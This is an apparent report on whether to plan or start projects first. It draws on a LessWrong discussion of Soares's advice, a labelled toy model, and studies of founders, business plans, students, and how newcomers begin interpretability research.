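A user called Benquo agreed with Soares about cooking, camping and painting a mural, since a cook, for example, can taste whether the dinner came out right. He worried about projects where feedback comes mainly through other people's approval. Startup founders can spend their time matching investors' idea of a business rather than finding a product that sells at a profit, even though many people consider founding a startup very practical. He thought doing nothing was at least unlikely to do harm.

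The reply was that people also need some social feedback. Those who lose touch with what others think may be unable to explain a real insight to anyone, and some end up breaking with their community. Both points apply to Alice. Her promotions would mostly measure her managers' approval, but she could do nothing at the UN without other people's support, so learning to win it wouldn't be a waste of time.

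Raemon had a narrower worry about people with no technical skill, who often notice that others are failing to coordinate and decide to fix it because they feel they understand people. He thinks this work takes as much specialist knowledge as technical work, and that each failed attempt to rally people around a new solution makes the next attempt harder. Soares treats a failed plan as a lesson for the person who tried it, but in these cases the failure also hurts other people. Becoming a senator, one of Soares's sample plans, carries this risk because it involves a lot of rallying.

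Another commenter agreed that coordination problems are about as hard as beating the stock market, but thought beginners should still practice on them where they would lose little by failing. The commenter had worked at an online car dealership where the salespeople didn't know which cars the company was advertising or at what price. A product manager fixed this by asking a colleague in marketing to forward the salespeople a daily spreadsheet. This took five minutes, and he would have lost only that time if it hadn't worked.

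A user called Elizabeth pointed out the opposite mistake to inaction, which is to grab whatever is nearby to look busy. Kingsley accepted that people do this, but thought that people in the LessWrong community more often err by doing nothing. He based this on his impression of the people he knew, so readers can't use it to work out which mistake they are making.

### An invented example

Nobody in the discussion used numbers. The example below, invented for this report, shows how much depends on the points the writers raised.

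Suppose that a plan's quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that people discover it only by trying the plan. One person tries *n* unrelated plans and keeps the best. The chance that all of them fall below some quality *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the best one has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.5 for one try, 0.67 for two and 0.9 for nine. A second person thinks first, which takes no time or effort, and then tries a single plan with a quality of 0.75.

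If each try subtracts 0.01 from the result, the first person does best by stopping after nine. The ninth try adds 1/90 to the average, slightly more than it subtracts, and a tenth would add only 1/110. Nine tries leave 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, while the planner has 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74. If each try subtracts 0.1, the first person does best by stopping after two, which leaves 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47, while the planner has 0.65. The planner does better once each try subtracts more than about 0.02.

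All this assumes that people can recognize their best plan. If feedback is worthless, they can do no better than keep one at random. Its average quality is 0.5 however many plans they have tried, so extra tries only waste effort. Benquo's founders could do worse than random, because they would keep whichever plan won the most approval.

If Raemon's objection is right, each try carries a larger burden, some of which falls on people who never agreed to bear it. The example also includes Elizabeth's busy person, who makes nine tries and loses 0.1 on each. The total loss of 0.9 cancels everything this person gains, leaving them only as well off as Bob, who never tried anything.

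The planner could also keep trying plans after the first. If each try subtracts 0.01, someone who starts at 0.75 and tries seven more plans ends up with 0.81, the same as someone who never planned, even though the planning itself subtracted nothing. Soares's claim that the quality of the first plan matters little is true here because each try subtracts so little. If each try subtracts 0.1, the planner should stop at the first plan, so the result depends entirely on that plan's quality.

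The example leaves out Soares's expectation that each failed plan will suggest a better one, which would make trying more valuable. But the example also lets people return to their best plan at the end, which they often can't do in life.

### Founders who stated what they expected

No one seems to have randomly assigned young people to plan their careers or dive in. The closest experiments studied founders of small firms. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomized trials, with 759 firms in total, from Milan in 2016 and 2017, Turin in 2018 and London in 2019. Many of the firms were startups, though the London trial also included more established ones.

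The researchers randomly assigned all the founders to one of two versions of a training course, which had the same topics, instructors and number of sessions. Everyone learned to lay out their business on a one-page chart and to gather evidence through interviews, surveys and experiments. Half could use these tools however they liked. The instructors pushed the other half to explain why they expected their business to work, draw predictions from that explanation, test them, and revise their beliefs based on the results.

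One man in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He believed his customers didn't understand technology and only wanted their problem solved, so he predicted that he would sell more by advertising solutions than products. He began to advertise some memory cards as the solution for particular devices, and they sold much better than the rest. Memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants phoned the founders about once every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. About a third of the firms gave up their project in that time. Founders who had learned to test predictions were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up, and on average did so 2.7 weeks sooner. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change (a major change in what they offered or whom they sold it to) and 3.7 points less likely to make more than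 two.

They earned about €7,000 more on average, but this result is less certain because many firms earned nothing, one took in nearly €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial showed a clear difference on its own. It is also unclear whether the extra quitting was good. Camuffo and colleagues count it as a benefit because it saves people from projects with no future, but nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have earned.

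These trials can't settle whether to start or plan first, since everyone in them had already picked a problem to work on and both groups learned to collect feedback. They do bear on Soares's condition that Alice must be good at changing her mind, which he passes over quickly. Both groups had the same tools for gathering evidence, but people who first said what they expected to find, and why, made different decisions. Raemon's puzzle players also stated their expectations but hardly adjusted them, so the method doesn't always work. Alice could still write down what she should see after a year if her plan is sound, though she would wait much longer for an answer than a shopkeeper testing an advertisement.

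The trials also cast some doubt on Soares's promise that a first plan will "change rapidly". In the 2016 Milan trial of 116 startups, published as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), trained founders made radical changes more often than the others. Across all 759 firms in the trials, that difference disappeared. Trained founders tended to change course once, and those who did performed better than trained founders who changed repeatedly. This correlation doesn't show that repeated changes hurt performance, since a founder with a bad idea may need more of them.

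### Founders who wrote business plans

Research on business plans is closer to the choice between planning and starting, but the evidence is weaker because founders decide whether to write a plan. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), in *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, combined earlier studies of small firms. Planning helped overall, but how much depended on how new the firm was and the culture it operated in. They recommended that founders plan and learn at the same time.

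Francis Greene and Christian Hopp used a survey of more than 1,000 would-be founders in the United States between 2005 and 2011, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School (2017), and matched those who wrote a formal plan with similar people who didn't. The planners were 16 percent more likely to reach viability, which meant bringing in more cash than they spent. Matching can account only for traits the survey recorded, and founders who write a plan may also be more determined.

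Greene (2018), in *Too early, too late, or just right?*, advises against making the plan the first task. In a follow-up study, he and Hopp found that founders did better when they waited, kept the writing short, and did it alongside the other work of starting up. Someone who has already talked to customers or priced equipment has more to put in a plan.

In *Small Business Planning is Sticky* (2025), Kevin Mole and Ketan Goswami used a yearly government survey to follow small British firms from 2016 to 2023. Firms with a plan usually kept planning, and firms without one rarely started. They found no consistent link between planning and sales per employee, and one group of older exporting firms did very well without formal plans. But when they used statistical models meant to isolate the effect of planning, it seemed to raise productivity, especially in the smallest firms. Because the result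 depends on the method, the study doesn't strongly support either side.

A written business plan is also a poor stand-in for backchaining. Mole and Goswami cite earlier research in which founders rarely updated their plans or looked at them again, and other work suggesting that organizations sometimes plan to look legitimate. So planners can fall into Benquo's trap as easily as people who dive in. Mole and Goswami also describe a 2000 study by Michael Frese and colleagues that sorted business owners by how they acted. Those who dealt with their most pressing problem first, and took opportunities as they came, did better than formal planners. Owners who only reacted, with no plan, did worst. The most successful owners seem much like the person Soares has in mind, who always knows the next step and is ready to drop it.

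In their *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2023), Maik Hamann, Oliver Halw and Thomas Guenther found that planning had a stronger link with performance in organizations that faced more uncertainty, where one might expect it to help least. They drew on 183 samples, according to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023). But unlike a high school student, a corporation can pay people to keep its plans up to date and has managers who already know their industry.

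### Students who tried the problem first

Education researchers have tested more directly whether it helps to try something before being taught how. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies between students who worked on problems before a lesson on a new concept and students who had the lesson first. Those who tried the problems first learned more, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Instruction Then Problem-Solving, or Vice Versa?* If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first would outscore about 64 percent of those who had the lesson first.

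About half the comparisons took place in real classrooms without full random assignment, and a little over a third involved undergraduates. These comparisons are much better evidence than Soares's experience with *Model Theory*, though they measured learning in classes and he studied alone from a book.

Both groups of students got the lesson, however. They struggled with a problem a teacher had chosen, and then somebody who knew the answer explained it. A new researcher with a good supervisor is in a similar position, but Alice has nobody to explain how to change the world after she tries.

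### Reading and doing in alignment research

Neel Nanda trains newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and he wants them to start quickly. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he allows a month at most for the basics, including coding a simple language model from scratch. He then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of a week or two, dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks really promising. He warns newcomers not to spend months reading papers before they write any code.

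Nanda can recommend this because each attempt takes little time in his field. A beginner can often make a new graph every few minutes, and should switch to another approach after two hours of learning nothing. AI tools have made attempts even quicker. Nanda was struck by how much his trainees had improved in half a year, and he credited much of this to better language models for coding.

He is less attached to plans than Soares. He often spends more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be, and he tells beginners that this is fine. But he expects them to spend at least an hour after each small project going over what they tried, what went wrong, and what they would do differently. Soares asks for a "reflective state of mind" but doesn't set aside any time for it.

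Nanda also doesn't expect beginners to choose their problems well. Researchers develop that judgment slowly because it takes so long to find out whether a choice was good, and beginners often become confident in their ideas before they learn to doubt the bad ones. He suggests that they take a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper. Either way, someone more experienced has done part of the planning, as MIRI did for Soares with its course list.

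Experienced researchers misjudge directions too. Nanda now regards many papers on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts mixed together inside a model, as part of a fad, including some he worked on. He thinks small refinements to the tool are no longer worth much, though he doesn't dismiss the tool itself. The researchers had quick feedback, but not on whether their work mattered, which is the problem Wentworth warned about.

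In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda attributed his success mostly to luck. He had entered a tiny field just as interest in it was growing, so he soon became one of its most experienced people. He also thought he was good at creating and taking opportunities. Soares also gives much of the credit to luck, which a beginner can't copy.

Other researchers give similar advice for different reasons. Daniel Tan used to avoid projects that someone else had said they would do. He now thinks he worried too much, since the other person might never get around to it and he would have learned a lot by doing the work anyway. In *leogao's shortform*, leogao tells people early in their careers to pick work that motivates them and teaches them a lot, even if something else is more important, so that they can aim higher later. leogao gives this advice despite thinking that most well-executed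 research is useless because it goes in the wrong direction, which seems like a reason to plan first.

One reader of Nanda's guide asked whether a newcomer should spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda suggested trying some of the basics, because a weekend project would teach newcomers more about whether the work suits them than a lot of reading would. He added that trying things would help less if their main concern was the research's theory of change.
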